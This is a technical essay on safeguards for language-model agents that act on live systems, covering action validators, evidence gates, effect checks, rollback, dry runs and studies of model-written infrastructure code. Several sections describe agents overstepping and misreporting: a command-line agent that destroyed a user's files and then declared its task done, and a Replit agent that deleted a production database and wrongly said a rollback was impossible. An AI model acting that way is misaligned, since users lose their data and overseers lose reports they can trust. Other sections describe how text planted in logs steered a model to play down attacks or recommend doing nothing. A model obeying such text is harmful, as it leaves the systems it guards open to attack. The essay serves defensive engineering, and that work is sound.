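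The four commands to block the attacker's address met the validator's requirements because each was well formed and used a permitted action. Containment here means only that the model chose an action from the list. Blocking an address leaves the account open, so an intruder who knows the password can connect from another address.

The result would be worse if the model confused the attacker's address with that of the shop's payment provider. The command would pass every check, because "block address" is on the list, the address is valid, and the firewall program is approved. The shop would then stop taking payments. Koutidis and colleagues include this kind of self-inflicted outage among the attacker's goals, and say in their overview of the system that the validator prevents it. The checks they describe can't do so, because they test the form of an address and not whose it is. Elsewhere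 in the paper they are more exact, and acknowledge that an attacker can still influence the choice of action and argument.

### Command syntax, action and target

A closed vocabulary with checked templates removes one route of attack. If the model never writes commands, planted text can't reach a shell as a command, even when the model misdiagnoses the incident. This protects against a common class of flaw. *SoK*, a review of attacks on agents (Dehghantanha, 2026), cites a study that found 19 flaws across 11 agent frameworks that let attackers run their own code. The protection depends on the templates and argument checks as well as the schema.

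Hostile text can still influence which action and target the model chooses. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured this in *Poisoning the Watchtower* with a real model, GPT-4o mini, whereas the GIRA tests had used a script. They planted text in synthetic logs of attacks, 120 for each test condition, and counted how often the model played down the attack or recommended doing nothing. One defence marked every log field as untrusted data. Another also restricted the model to fixed answers, such as three prewritten recommendations.

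| Task | No defence | Fields marked | Fields marked, answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying the event | 21% | 8% | 12% |
| Summarising the incident | 38% | 31% | 16% |
| Recommending a response | 21% | 13% | 8% |
| Average | 26.6% | 17.3% | 11.8% |

On average, most of the improvement came from marking the fields. Restricting the model to a fixed list of answers helped with summaries and, to a lesser extent, recommendations. It didn't help with classification, where attacks succeeded slightly more often than with marking alone. The model had misread the evidence before choosing from the list, and the list included a wrong answer. No format restriction prevents that error. The tests used one older, small model, so the rates may not hold for current systems.

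The results complicate the advice to include a way to decline. Intruders often want no response, so an action such as "none" is an easy target for planted text. Pandey and Bhujang recommend letting a model advise inaction only when explicit evidence that software can check supports it. An option that passes the incident to a person is safer than one that closes it.

Rejecting a proposal can also let an attack continue. *PocketAgents* (Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior, 2026) tested agents in a network where accepted proposals took effect. The agents had to submit a report in a fixed format, and the only action available was a network block. In 13 of 18 trials, the block contained the attack at the first machine. In four, the model failed to produce a valid final report, so the system did nothing and the attack ran to completion, infecting seven machines and stealing four files. The remaining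 trial ended the same way after the model submitted a valid report that recommended no action.

Three of the four invalid reports came from GPT-4o mini, which wrote its analysis as ordinary prose. Constrained decoding could have ensured that the reports were in the right format, but not that they were correct. GPT-5.2 contained the attack in all six of its trials. Every block was on the attacker's address and port, but Barbieri and colleagues checked only afterwards whether the targets appeared in the telemetry. They didn't plant hostile text or include trials without an attack, so they couldn't measure how often the agents would block something harmless.

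One of their trials shows why an action's parameters matter. An outside address carried both the attacker's traffic on port 8888 and legitimate monitoring traffic on port 9200, and the agent blocked only the attacker's port. An action that takes only an address, like the one in Koutidis and colleagues' vocabulary, would have blocked the monitoring traffic as well.

Operators can reduce the remaining risk by limiting the harm each choice can do. A shop can keep a list of addresses that the agent may never block, including those of its payment provider, and make every other block expire after an hour unless someone renews it. Trusted evidence records can help confirm that a target was involved in the incident. When a person approves an action, the screen should show the original telemetry and mark the fields that outsiders can write, because a misled model may write a convincing explanation.

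These measures are easiest to apply to containment, and Koutidis and colleagues acknowledge that their vocabulary favours it. A block isolates a problem and is simple to lift. Repairs such as patching a program or rolling back a configuration need either a wider vocabulary or a person's approval, and a mistaken repair can do more harm than a mistaken block. If the checkout agent can roll back releases, for example, its list of permitted versions should leave out any with a known security flaw, because a rollback to one of them would look like an ordinary repair.

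## Should every action be tied to an observed effect?

A validator that checks only form, targets and permissions may accept an action chosen by a misled model. A system can tie that choice to measurements by requiring evidence before the action and checking its effects afterward.

For the checkout plan, the validator looks up the cited failure rate of 9% in the monitoring database and confirms that the reading exists, is recent and concerns checkout. After the rollback, monitoring software tests the plan's prediction. The two checks catch different mistakes:

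| Mistake | Evidence requirement | Effect check |
|---|---|---|
| The model invented the 9% | Rejects the plan | Never runs |
| The 9% belongs to the shopping cart, and checkout is healthy | Rejects the plan, if it compares targets | Passes, because checkout never had a fault |
| A bank's outage causes the failures | Accepts the plan | Fails, unless the bank recovers in time |
| The rollback breaks another service | Accepts the plan | Passes, because it reads only checkout's failure rate |

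### What counts as evidence

Chemical engineers have worked out a fairly detailed evidence requirement. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas et al., 2026) defines a series of checks, called ADMIT, for actions that a language model recommends in an industrial plant. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) builds these checks into an agent for a simulated plant that makes acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. The agent can change a controller's target or the feed rate, start a standby pump, operate auxiliary equipment such as emergency cooling, or do nothing. With each command, it must submit a record of its evidence, the checks it made, the hazard it is addressing and its reasons.

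Conventional software passes the record through four gates:

| Gate | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T0: record integrity | The record is complete, and its references are valid | A missing field fails |
| T1: evidence | The cited evidence is in a trusted ledger and meets the command's requirements | Venting gas from the reactor requires evidence about pressure |
| T2: hazard | The record identifies the relevant hazard | A record with no hazard fails |
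| T3: authority and procedure | The agent may take this action in the plant's current mode, and has followed the procedure | Before a controller's target changes, someone must have verified its measurement |

T3 also covers the agent's stated confidence, whether the action is reversible and, for some actions, a recovery plan. Under Misra and colleagues' rules, a record that fails any of these gates gets no score, however well it does at the others, so it can't be ranked.

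The platform compiles the ledger from measurements, alarms, pump states and trends, and the model can't add to it. Each entry includes a hash of the one before, so later tampering would be detectable.

The model's own diagnosis does not count as evidence, because a model could then justify any action by asserting the fault that calls for it. The top-ranked diagnosis was also often wrong. When the monitoring software first confirmed a problem, GPT-5 nano ranked a true fault first in 15 of 20 scenarios, and a rule-based program did so in 14. Both included a true fault in their top three in every scenario, so a diagnosis is useful for deciding what to examine next.

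T2 doesn't require a complete diagnosis either. Misra and colleagues ask for enough understanding of the hazard to justify the chosen action, and they treat "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as valid actions when the evidence is poor. By that standard, an agent that can't explain why checkout is failing could still move customers to the standby.

### Twelve blocked proposals out of twenty

Vyas and Mercangöz tested the gates offline with a program that submitted predefined inadmissible proposals, one for each of the 20 scenarios. The gates blocked 12 of the 20 proposals. T0 stopped four attempts to bypass a protective function. T1 stopped six requests for gas venting or emergency cooling that lacked the required evidence. T2 stopped none, and T3 stopped two changes to a controller's target that skipped steps in the procedure.

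Vyas and Mercangöz don't report what happened to the other eight. If the gates admitted them, the gates missed 40% of the proposals designed to fail, which would be a poor result on violations that the testers chose themselves. Perhaps the test program produced something acceptable in those scenarios. The software and run records are public, so outsiders could probably find out. Until someone does, the test shows that the gates can block certain violations, but not how often they do. Vyas and Mercangöz, who both helped design ADMIT, present the test as an illustration of the mechanism.

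Only six of the 12 blocks depended on evidence. Of the other six, a closed vocabulary would have excluded the four attempts to bypass protection, and an ordinary policy rule could have caught the two incomplete procedures. The gates did, however, admit all 20 records from a second program, which used simulations to choose the best permitted action or to escalate.

Language models had more trouble with the records. In the main trials, ADMIT often rejected proposals because procedure steps were missing or in the wrong order, or because the cited evidence wasn't in the ledger. The model could then make up to three more attempts. In one version, it could correct the record without changing the commands. That is reasonable if the model has only mislabelled a reading, but it also lets a model choose an action without considering the evidence and then search for a citation that passes.

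With the gates, the average GPT-5 nano decision took 28 seconds instead of 8, and the 20 scenarios used 4.8 million tokens instead of 0.9 million, though differences in the planning step may account for part of the increase.

An agent can cite real readings to justify a harmful action. In one simulated fault, an agent without ADMIT's gates lowered the target level of a leaking drum, which drained the drum faster and stopped the plant after about 23 minutes instead of 46. An agent with the gates could have cited real readings for the same command. Gates T0 to T3 don't predict physical effects, and ADMIT leaves that to an optional simulation gate, T4.

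### Limits on reading and on targets

Barbieri and colleagues tested PocketAgents, network-defence agents that are limited in what they can read as well as what they can request. Each agent has a *manifest*, a file that lists the events that can start an investigation, the permitted actions and the fields the agent's report must contain. The manifest also caps the number of queries and the number of records each query returns. The agent reads from a single read-only store of telemetry and has no shell. If it uses up its queries without reaching a conclusion, the system takes no action.

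Barbieri and colleagues set three conditions for accepting a report. It must have the right format, its action must appear in the manifest, and its targets must appear in the telemetry the agent retrieved. Their software enforced only the first two, and they checked the third after the trials. Enforcing the third during an incident is harder because one machine can have several names. In the shop, for example, telemetry might list a copy of the checkout service by its network address, while the plan uses the service's name. Software has to match the two before it can check whether the target appeared.

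Requiring only that the target appear in telemetry is also a weak condition. In the trial where one address carried both the attacker's traffic and legitimate monitoring traffic, the agent's queries returned both ports, so a block on the monitoring port would have met all three conditions. A useful evidence requirement has to specify what the telemetry must show about the target. For a block, that could be suspicious behaviour on that port. For a rollback, it could be failures that began after the release, on copies that run it.

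In one trial, an attack succeeded because the system acted only on a report in the agent's final answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote eight reports during its investigation but left the report out of its last answer, so the system did nothing. Barbieri and colleagues defend the rule, arguing that an earlier report could contain a conclusion the agent had since abandoned. Automatically requesting the missing report would have been a simple remedy.

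### Checking what the action did

An agent can check its own work and still miss the damage. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly describes a user who asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had worked and moved each file to the nonexistent folder, which destroyed the files one by one. It then listed the original folder, found it empty and declared this stage complete.

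The last step checked an effect, but the wrong one, because the source folder is empty after either a successful move or a deletion. Counting the files at the destination would have distinguished the two. The account is second-hand and covers one user's experience, but it fits the collection of 207 incidents, in which most agents continued as if nothing had gone wrong.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), the repair agent with the conditional guarantee, includes the effect check in the repair process. It uses separate agents to detect, diagnose and repair faults, and another to undo failed repairs. After an attempt, separate tests check whether the alerts have cleared, the system is healthy and its workloads run.

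They call their safety rule *transactional no-regression*. Let *m(s)* measure how bad a state *s* is, for example by counting active alerts, and suppose an attempted repair takes the system from state *s0* to state *sn*. The rule is then:

```
Keep the changes if         m(sn) ≤ m(s0)
Otherwise undo them and return to s0
```

The system may get worse during an attempt, since restarting copies reduces capacity, but it can't end the attempt worse than it began. The agent can therefore try a second remedy without adding to the damage from the first. This doesn't hold if someone else changes the system in the meantime.

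The rule compares the system after a repair with the system before it, but a better comparison is with what would have happened without the repair. Suppose the bank's outage ends during the attempt, and checkout's failure rate would have fallen from 9% to 0.4% on its own. If the agent's change holds the rate at 5%, the rule keeps the change because 5% is better than 9%. The rule may also undo a good repair if a second fault occurs during it.

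The best available figures come from the live test cluster that Clark and colleagues built, where separate software checked whether each staged failure was gone. One configuration of STRATUS found the right cause in 61.5% of cases, repaired the failure in 78.5%, and did both in 54.8%, so about 30% of its successful repairs came without the right diagnosis. Clark and Su also co-wrote the STRATUS paper, so this wasn't an independent test. The figures cover the whole agent, so they don't isolate the undo mechanism's contribution. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a mapping study, lists the rollback of agent actions among practices whose evidence comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

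### What undoing a step can't restore

To undo a change, the executor needs an earlier state to return to. It can put checkout back on v42 only while the cluster still stores v42. Vanlightly recommends techniques from databases and file systems, such as recording each operation before carrying it out, keeping old versions of data, correcting errors with new entries instead of overwriting, and making backups that nothing can alter. Engineers have to set these up before the incident.

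Some effects spread beyond the system. Once a customer has read a mistaken email, the shop can apologise but can't undo the reading. If checkout charges someone twice, the shop can refund the money, but the refund only compensates for the extra charge without erasing it, and it can fail too. In the simulated acetone plant, closing a valve doesn't put the vented hydrogen back into the reactor, so ADMIT requires a recovery plan before it admits the venting.

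A restart cannot truly be undone, even though it looks harmless. It discards whatever the program held in memory, which may include half-finished orders. It may also destroy the evidence an engineer would need to find a memory leak.

Undoing a change can also erase edits that someone else made after it. Suppose the executor saves checkout's configuration at 14:08 and then rolls back the release. An engineer raises the memory limit at 14:10. If the executor restores the saved configuration at 14:13, the engineer's new limit is lost. It would be safer to reverse only the fields that the plan changed, and to stop if anyone has edited them since. Even then, orders that customers placed in the meantime remain in the database, in the format used by the release running at the time.

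The agent shouldn't decide whether an action is reversible. Vanlightly also recounts how an agent from the software company Replit deleted a user's production database and said a rollback was impossible. The user tried one anyway and recovered the data. The opposite mistake would be more dangerous, because an agent that wrongly expects to be able to undo a deletion has less reason to avoid it. Engineers should record how to undo each type of action and how long that remains possible, and test the procedure.

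### How much a recovery proves

A system can recover after a wrong repair. Suppose the shop's engineers give a probability of 0.5 that v42 caused the failures, which would make the rollback the right repair. If it is right, the failure rate recovers within five minutes with probability 0.9. If it is wrong, the rate still recovers with probability 0.4, because the bank's outage may end or the restart of the copies may relieve the symptom. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

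```
P(right | recovery)    = 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4)
                       = 0.45 / 0.65 ≈ 0.69

P(right | no recovery) = 0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6)
                       = 0.05 / 0.35 ≈ 0.14
```

With these numbers, the effect check is better at detecting a wrong repair than at confirming a right one. After a recovery, there is still almost one chance in three that the rollback was the wrong repair. A failure to recover lowers the probability that it was the right repair from 0.5 to 0.14.

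The STRATUS figures follow a similar pattern. That configuration repaired 89% of the failures whose cause it had found and 62% of the others, so a successful repair raised the probability of a correct diagnosis only from 0.62 to 0.70. The successful repairs worked even when the diagnosis was wrong, so the calculation measures confidence in the agent's explanation. That confidence matters when engineers use the explanation to prevent the next incident. If the shop wrongly credits the rollback, its engineers may search v42 for a bug that isn't there, and the agent may learn to respond to every bank outage with a rollback.

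A more specific prediction would help, and the executor could get one by rolling back five of the ten copies first. If v42 is at fault, the five copies on v41 should recover while the other five keep failing. If the bank's outage has ended, all ten should recover together. Suppose this split appears with probability 0.85 when v42 is the cause and 0.02 when it isn't. Seeing it would raise the probability that the rollback is right from 0.5 to about 0.98.

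The drawback is that half the customers stay on a faulty release for a few more minutes. The two releases must also be able to run side by side safely, which they can't if v42 has changed the format of stored orders.

Checking the same failure rate again an hour later adds much less evidence that v42 was the cause, because the rate would also stay low if a bank outage had ended. The second check is still worth doing because it can show whether failures have risen again.

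### Where a universal rule breaks down

Preventive work has no symptom to cite. If checkout's security certificate expires on Friday, a rule requiring a symptom would make the agent wait until customers see warnings. The agent can instead cite a recorded condition, such as the expiry date. Software can later confirm that checkout presents the new certificate, but it can't observe the outage that the renewal prevented. The benefit of preventive actions can be seen only across many cases, as in the fifteen-month comparison of Narya's actions on virtual machines.

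Other effects take longer to appear than any convenient check lasts, as with the payment release that slowly fills its memory, so the choice of deadline matters. In the checkout plan, the model chose the deadline, the measurement and the threshold, so it could write a prediction that was almost certain to come true. Misra and colleagues avoid a similar weakness in their test of physical consequences by fixing the minimum period in the plant's profile, so that the model under evaluation can't shorten it to leave out delayed harm. For live effect checks, engineers should likewise set the measurement, the threshold and the minimum period for each action type, and the model should only be able to make them stricter.

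Telemetry can be false even if no attacker has forged it. One of the faults in Vyas and Mercangöz's plant makes a pressure sensor read 1.2 bar too low. A reactor at 3.9 bar, just below the first protective limit of 4.0, would then show 2.7 bar, below its normal 3.0. A ledger would preserve that number, and an agent that relied on it would have no reason to lower the pressure. In a separate test, the monitoring software detected this fault within a minute because the reading no longer fitted the other measurements. For actions with serious consequences, a second, independent measurement is therefore more useful than better protection of the first.

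An accurate measurement can also mislead. If the agent moves all traffic from checkout to the standby, checkout has no failed requests because it receives none. The effect check would pass even if the standby were failing every request. The check should include the number of completed orders across the whole shop, which falls if customers can't buy.

The strictest form of the rule fails when monitoring breaks down. If the monitoring database is offline, no plan can cite a current reading, including a plan to restart the database. The shop needs a source of readings outside that database, such as a small program on another network that tries to place a test order every minute.

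### Exemptions and their terms

These cases count against requiring a symptom and a confirmed effect for every action. They don't justify letting the agent act without a reason that software can look up. The amount of evidence should depend on what a mistake would cost and whether anyone could reverse it. For the shop, the terms might look like this:

| Action | Evidence before | Check after | Other terms |
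|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs and measurements | None | None | Read-only account; limit on queries |
| Pass the incident to a person | None | Someone accepts it within a set time | Always available |
| Restart one copy | An open alert on that service | The copy is serving requests | Limit per hour |
| Block an address or move traffic | A symptom linked to the target; no cause needed | The symptom stops and orders continue | A block expires; traffic moves back on a set condition |
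| Renew a certificate | The recorded expiry date | The new certificate is in use | Maintenance window |
| Roll back a release | Failures that began after the release, on copies running it | Comparison of old and new copies where possible | The way back still works |
| Delete data | A recorded reason, such as an expired retention date | Too late to prevent harm | Tested backup; a person's approval |

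Reading has to be exempt from the evidence requirement because it is how the agent finds evidence. Escalation needs no evidence either, since an agent that can't justify any repair should be able to ask for help. Closing an alert without acting should meet the same requirement as a repair.

The row on restarts reflects another approach, limiting the available actions so tightly that a wrong diagnosis does little harm. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) applies this approach to applications made of many small services. A read-only agent diagnoses the fault, and a planning agent proposes repairs built from seven typed operations. A small trusted program checks each proposal's scope, types of effect and conflicts before execution. The planner has up to three attempts, and another agent reviews the accepted proposal. The safety argument doesn't require trust in any of the agents. But an agent that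 keeps restarting healthy copies of checkout can still cause an outage, which is why the table includes an hourly limit.

Engineers should attach exemptions to action types in advance. If an exemption depended on the model describing the situation as urgent, an attacker could trigger it by planting text that made the situation seem urgent. Misra and colleagues apply this principle to authority, which can narrow during an incident but can't expand because the model's output describes a broader action as necessary.

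Emergency actions need separate rules because waiting for good evidence may be riskier than acting. If the test orders fail and the monitoring database returns no data, the shop could allow the agent to show customers a maintenance page, which stops new orders but does not change stored data. The permission would cover that one action and end after fifteen minutes unless a person renewed it.

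## Dry runs in infrastructure and network management

An effect check can find a mistake only after the change. A dry run can find some mistakes beforehand.

Three common tools offer such a preview. HashiCorp's Terraform creates and changes cloud resources, such as servers and networks, to match a written description, a practice called infrastructure as code. Its preview is called a plan, but it is a forecast, whereas an action plan is a proposal. Kubernetes has a server-side dry run, and Ansible, which runs lists of tasks called playbooks on many machines, has check mode.

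| | Terraform plan | Kubernetes server-side dry run | Ansible check mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computes | The changes that would make the real system match its description | The object that Kubernetes would store | The changes each task would make |
| Catches | Missing values, broken references, unexpected deletions | Forbidden requests, invalid values, breaches of admission rules | Files and settings that differ from the playbook |
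| Skips | Whether the cloud provider accepts the change and the software then works | Everything after storage, including starting copies | Tasks whose modules lack check mode, and some that depend on earlier results |
| Possible side effects | None on the infrastructure, but planning can run outside programs | None, if every admission controller describes itself correctly | Real changes from tasks exempted from check mode |

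### How the previews work

Terraform keeps a record, called the state, of the objects it manages. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* explains that planning starts by updating this record from the real objects. Terraform then compares the record with the written configuration and lists the changes that would make the real objects match the configuration. If the configuration gives checkout's server group 10 machines and an engineer has raised the number to 12 by hand, the plan shows a reduction from 12 to 10, which a reviewer can stop. Two options weaken this check. The `-refresh=false` option makes Terraform ignore changes made outside it, and `-target` limits the plan to part of the system and its dependencies.

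Planning in Terraform doesn't change any infrastructure, but it normally locks the state, Terraform's record of that infrastructure, so other runs have to wait. A configuration can also contain an "external" data source, which runs a program on the machine that computes the plan. If a model wrote the configuration, the validator should reject any external data source before planning starts.

A server-side dry run sends Kubernetes the real request with an added marker. Kubernetes puts the request through the usual admission controllers and validation, then returns the resulting object without storing it. A dry run requires the same permissions as the real change, so an agent with a read-only account can't preview its own proposals and the validator has to do it instead.

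Admission controllers are the main risk of side effects during a dry run. Kubernetes' *KEP-576*, the design document for dry runs, gives the example of quotas. The controller that enforces a quota adjusts the remaining allowance when a request arrives, so a dry run could use up allowance without creating anything. Kubernetes therefore processes a dry run only if every admission controller involved has declared that it has no side effects during dry runs, according to Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019). The built-in controllers all support dry runs. For controllers that a company adds, the safeguard works only if the declaration is accurate.

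A successful dry run does not show that the software will start. According to the documentation for Knative, an add-on for running services on Kubernetes, during a dry run no controllers act on the object, no copies of the software start and nothing contacts outside systems. A dry run of the rollback can therefore succeed even if someone has deleted the stored copy of v41.

Misspelled fields can also pass a dry run. By default, Kubernetes drops a field it doesn't recognise and returns a warning. If an executor sends "replcas": 14 instead of "replicas": 14, the dry run succeeds and the number of copies stays at 10. The command-line tool kubectl turns on strict checking, which makes this an error. An executor that calls Kubernetes directly should do the same.

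Dry runs also reveal little about a plan with several steps, because each dry run starts from the stored state. In the three-step checkout repair, the dry run of start_standby stores nothing, so the dry run of shift_traffic starts from a cluster with no standby copies. If the first step created a new section of the cluster and the second put something in it, the second dry run would fail even though the plan was correct. Checking the order of steps still requires written preconditions.

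Ansible runs each task through a module, a small program for one kind of job, such as editing a file. According to Ansible's *Validating tasks*, modules that support check mode report the changes they would have made, while the others do nothing and report nothing. Tasks that depend on the results of earlier tasks may also produce no output. A playbook may therefore make changes when it is run normally, even if check mode reports none. TechTarget's *Try out an Ansible dry run in under 5 minutes* notes that check mode skips tasks that run shell commands, which are the ones an operator would most want to preview.

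A playbook can also exempt a task from check mode with the line `check_mode: false`, and the task then makes real changes during the preview. If a model writes the playbook, the validator has to search for this line before running the preview.

Preview output can contain secrets. A saved Terraform plan stores sensitive values as plain text, and Ansible's `--diff` option can reveal them. Software should remove secrets before the output reaches the model.

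### Zero copies of checkout

Suppose the agent decides to stop the failing requests by stopping checkout:

```json
{"type": "scale_service",
 "target": "checkout",
 "parameters": {"copies": 0}}
```

The schema permits any number from 0 to 20 because the shop normally keeps its standby at zero. The dry run also succeeds, because the executor's account has permission to scale checkout, zero is a valid number and no quota blocks the change. Kubernetes returns an object with zero copies. If the executor then sends the real request, Kubernetes stops all ten copies and nobody can buy anything.

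A policy rule can catch this by taking the role of the service into account:

```
scale_service on service T:
  BLOCK   if T is on the list of customer-facing services
          and copies < minimum_copies(T)
  ALLOW   otherwise
```

A minimum of one copy would block this plan but would still allow a plan that leaves one copy to handle the load of ten. If checkout receives 400 orders a minute and each copy can handle 50, the minimum should be at least 8. Engineers should maintain the list of customer-facing services themselves. If the rule inferred the list from current traffic, a monitoring failure that made checkout look idle would remove the protection.

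The shop can put the rule in the validator or in an admission controller. An admission controller also applies the rule to changes made by people and other scripts, and the dry run itself returns the error. But Kubernetes accepts changes to the number of copies through either an edit of the whole object or a separate scaling request, so the rule has to cover both.

Terraform's preview would be more informative here. If checkout ran on ten machines that Terraform managed individually, setting their number to zero would produce a plan with ten deletions. Terraform can output its plan in machine-readable form, and a rule that limits deletions can then block the change, whichever parameter caused it.

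### Between the preview and the change

A preview describes the system at the moment it runs. Suppose the agent previews a change at 14:10 and an engineer approves it at 14:40. If other changes arrive independently at an average rate of *r* per hour, the chance of at least one within *t* hours is:

```
P(at least one change) = 1 − e^(−r × t)
```

With six changes an hour, which is plausible during an incident, the chance of at least one change is 95% over half an hour and 0.3% over two seconds. Many of those changes would have nothing to do with the plan, but waiting for human approval, which is often the longest delay between check and execution, makes it more likely that the system changes before the plan runs.

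HashiCorp warns that other changes may alter what a configuration does after a preview, and advises checking the final plan again before applying it. Terraform can save that plan to a file. HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* explains that applying the file makes only the changes listed in it, so the executor can't do anything the reviewer didn't see. However, the list can become outdated. Terraform rejects a saved plan if another Terraform run has since changed its record of the infrastructure, but an edit made by hand in the cloud provider's console doesn't update that record, so Terraform still accepts the plan. If the saved plan raises checkout's server group from 10 machines to 14, and an engineer has meanwhile raised it to 20 in the console, applying the plan removes six machines during the incident.

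Kubernetes can detect such edits because every stored object has a version that changes with each write. An executor can include the version it read before the preview in its write, and Kubernetes returns a conflict error if the object has changed since. The version must come from that earlier read, because the one in a dry run's response isn't reliable. Any edit to the object causes a conflict, even an edit to an unrelated field, so the executor may have to retry several times on an object that changes often.

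A narrower check tests only the fields that matter. In JSON Patch, one of the formats Kubernetes accepts for changes, the rollback could look like this:

```json
[{"op": "test",
  "path": "/spec/template/spec/containers/0/image",
  "value": "shop/checkout:v42"},
 {"op": "replace",
  "path": "/spec/template/spec/containers/0/image",
  "value": "shop/checkout:v41"}]
```

Kubernetes makes the replacement only if checkout still runs v42. If a colleague has already rolled back by hand, the request fails and changes nothing, whereas the free-form command would have brought v42 back. The patch also keeps the memory limit that an engineer raised at 14:10.

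Each check covers a single object. Kubernetes has no transactions across several objects, so the three-step repair needs three separate requests, and anything may change between them. Neither check would detect that v42 had changed the format of stored orders, because the orders aren't part of the object.

Rerunning the whole validation just before execution checks more, including policy rules, the inventory and the state of other services, but leaves a gap of perhaps a second or two before the action runs. If the new preview differs from the one the engineer approved, the executor should stop and ask for approval again. The comparison has to ignore values that Kubernetes generates each time, such as timestamps and random identifiers, or it would reject every plan. The safest arrangement is to revalidate and then send a request conditional on the object's version or on specific fields.

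### Checking a network without touching it

Batfish lets network engineers preview a change without involving the live system. It reads the configuration files of a network's routers and computes how the network would behave. *Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026) distinguishes data-plane verification, which checks how a network forwards traffic, from control-plane verification, which checks that a configuration would produce the intended forwarding. Both need a specification, such as "the shop can reach its payment provider, and no visitor can reach the order database".

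Mondal, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?*, tested an early combination of GPT-4 with such tools. In the first task, GPT-4 translated one router's configuration from Cisco's format into Juniper's. Batfish checked for syntax errors, and another tool, Campion, checked for differences in behaviour between the two versions. A short program turned each finding into a plain-language prompt for GPT-4. The translation had no remaining errors after about 20 automatic prompts and two written by a person.

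The second task was to configure a network of seven routers in which internet providers could reach the customer but not each other. It took 12 automatic prompts and two human ones. GPT-4 couldn't fix errors reported for the network as a whole and kept switching between wrong strategies. It did better when each router had its own rule and the feedback named the router and the faulty part.

Some errors persisted even with precise feedback. One filter had to block routes carrying any of four tags, but GPT-4 wrote a filter that blocked only routes carrying all four. Batfish produced an example of a route that would get through, but this didn't help, so a person had to explain how to restructure the filter. GPT-4 also reintroduced errors it had already fixed.

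Mondal and colleagues summarise the benefit as the ratio of automatic to human prompts, which was 10 for the first task and 6 for the second. This ratio is a poor measure of quality because a model that makes more correctable mistakes scores higher. The researchers acknowledge that the ratio would fall with a near-perfect model. The study covered only two tasks, and the researchers pasted in the prompts by hand, so it shows that the method can work but not how often.

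Later work suggests that a checker can't make up for missing information about the network. *An LLM-based Agentic Framework for Accessible Network Control* (2025) tested an agent on a layered network of the kind common in data centres. With a syntax checker alone, none of its configurations were correct. Giving the model the relevant parts of the current configuration raised accuracy to 46.15%, and describing those parts in ordinary language raised it to 76.92%. More than 61% of trials needed at least one round of correction. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 13 cases, so the differences are uncertain.

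*Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* evaluates repairs using Batfish and specifications derived automatically from a working reference network. Models fixed fewer faults as the number of simultaneous causes rose, because they found only some of them. Deriving a specification this way saves work, but it can turn an incidental feature of the reference network into a requirement.

Changing a network can cause an outage even when the final configuration is correct, if one router changes before its neighbour. Bilal and colleagues regard such temporary failures as the harder part of changing a network. They also caution that the long record of network verification can justify requiring verification, but doesn't show that language-model agents have used it successfully.

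### Trials of model-written infrastructure code

Three studies tested infrastructure code written by language models. In *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Jouini (2026) gave models 186 requests for Amazon cloud infrastructure. Each Terraform configuration had to pass a check of syntax and field names, then a Terraform plan, then a policy written for that request. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) applied the first two checks to 510 configurations per model. In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025) used CloudFormation, Amazon's equivalent of Terraform, and deployed the code generated for 153 tasks in a test account.

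The table gives each result as a share of all tasks or configurations, except where it states otherwise.

| Study and model | Well-formed | Passes a Terraform plan | Deploys | Meets the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jouini: GPT-5.4, one attempt | 84.9% | 77.4% | – | 62.4% |
| Jouini: GPT-4o with documentation, one attempt | 85.5% | 75.3% | – | 70.4% |
| The same, with up to three retries | 95.7% | 91.9% | – | 84.4% |
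| Vargas and colleagues: GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 62.4% | – | – |
| Vargas and colleagues: Claude Opus 4 | 80.4% | 71.2% | – | – |
| Zhang and colleagues: average of six models, first attempt | – | – | 24.6% | – |
| The same, within 15 attempts | – | – | 74.8% | 25.2% of a sample of 51 |

None of the studies ran both a Terraform plan and a real deployment, so they can't show how many failed deployments a preview would have prevented. Zhang and colleagues found that 42.7% of syntactically correct templates failed to deploy. Some of the causes they describe, such as a service being unavailable in a region, are hard to detect from the template's text alone.

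The most common specific error in both languages was declaring a variable, such as the name of a network, without giving it a value. This error accounted for 346 of the 413 failed Terraform plans in the study by Vargas and colleagues, and was also the most frequent error in the study by Zhang and colleagues. Such a configuration is more incomplete than wrong, and software could often fill in the value for an operations agent from the live inventory. Adding a worked example to the prompt made the problem worse for the commercial models. The number of GPT-5.4's plans that passed fell from 185 to 133 out of 255, because the example used variables and the model did the same.

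Feedback from the checker helped considerably when it was specific. Zhang and colleagues found that telling the model only which stage had failed solved a further 4.6–17.6% of tasks, depending on the model. Giving it the full error message solved another 28.1–51.0%. Keeping the whole conversation also helped, because models without it tended to repeat errors they had already corrected. Claude 3.5's success rate rose from 30.2% to 95.5% within 15 attempts.

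Those attempts were real deployments in an empty account, which the researchers cleared after each one. An agent can't use this kind of trial and error on a shop's live system. Zhang and colleagues chose CloudFormation partly because it can remove everything a failed attempt created, whereas Terraform can leave resources half-built.

In Jouini's tests, retries with feedback raised GPT-4o's success rate from 70.4% to 84.4%. Most tasks passed within two attempts, and 16% used all four. An error message can report that a field doesn't exist without naming the right one, so a model that doesn't know the field gets little help from it. The retries also increased the number of tasks that failed only at the policy stage, from 9 to 14, because more configurations reached that stage. A team that tracks only syntax errors and failed previews would see both fall and miss the rise in policy failures.

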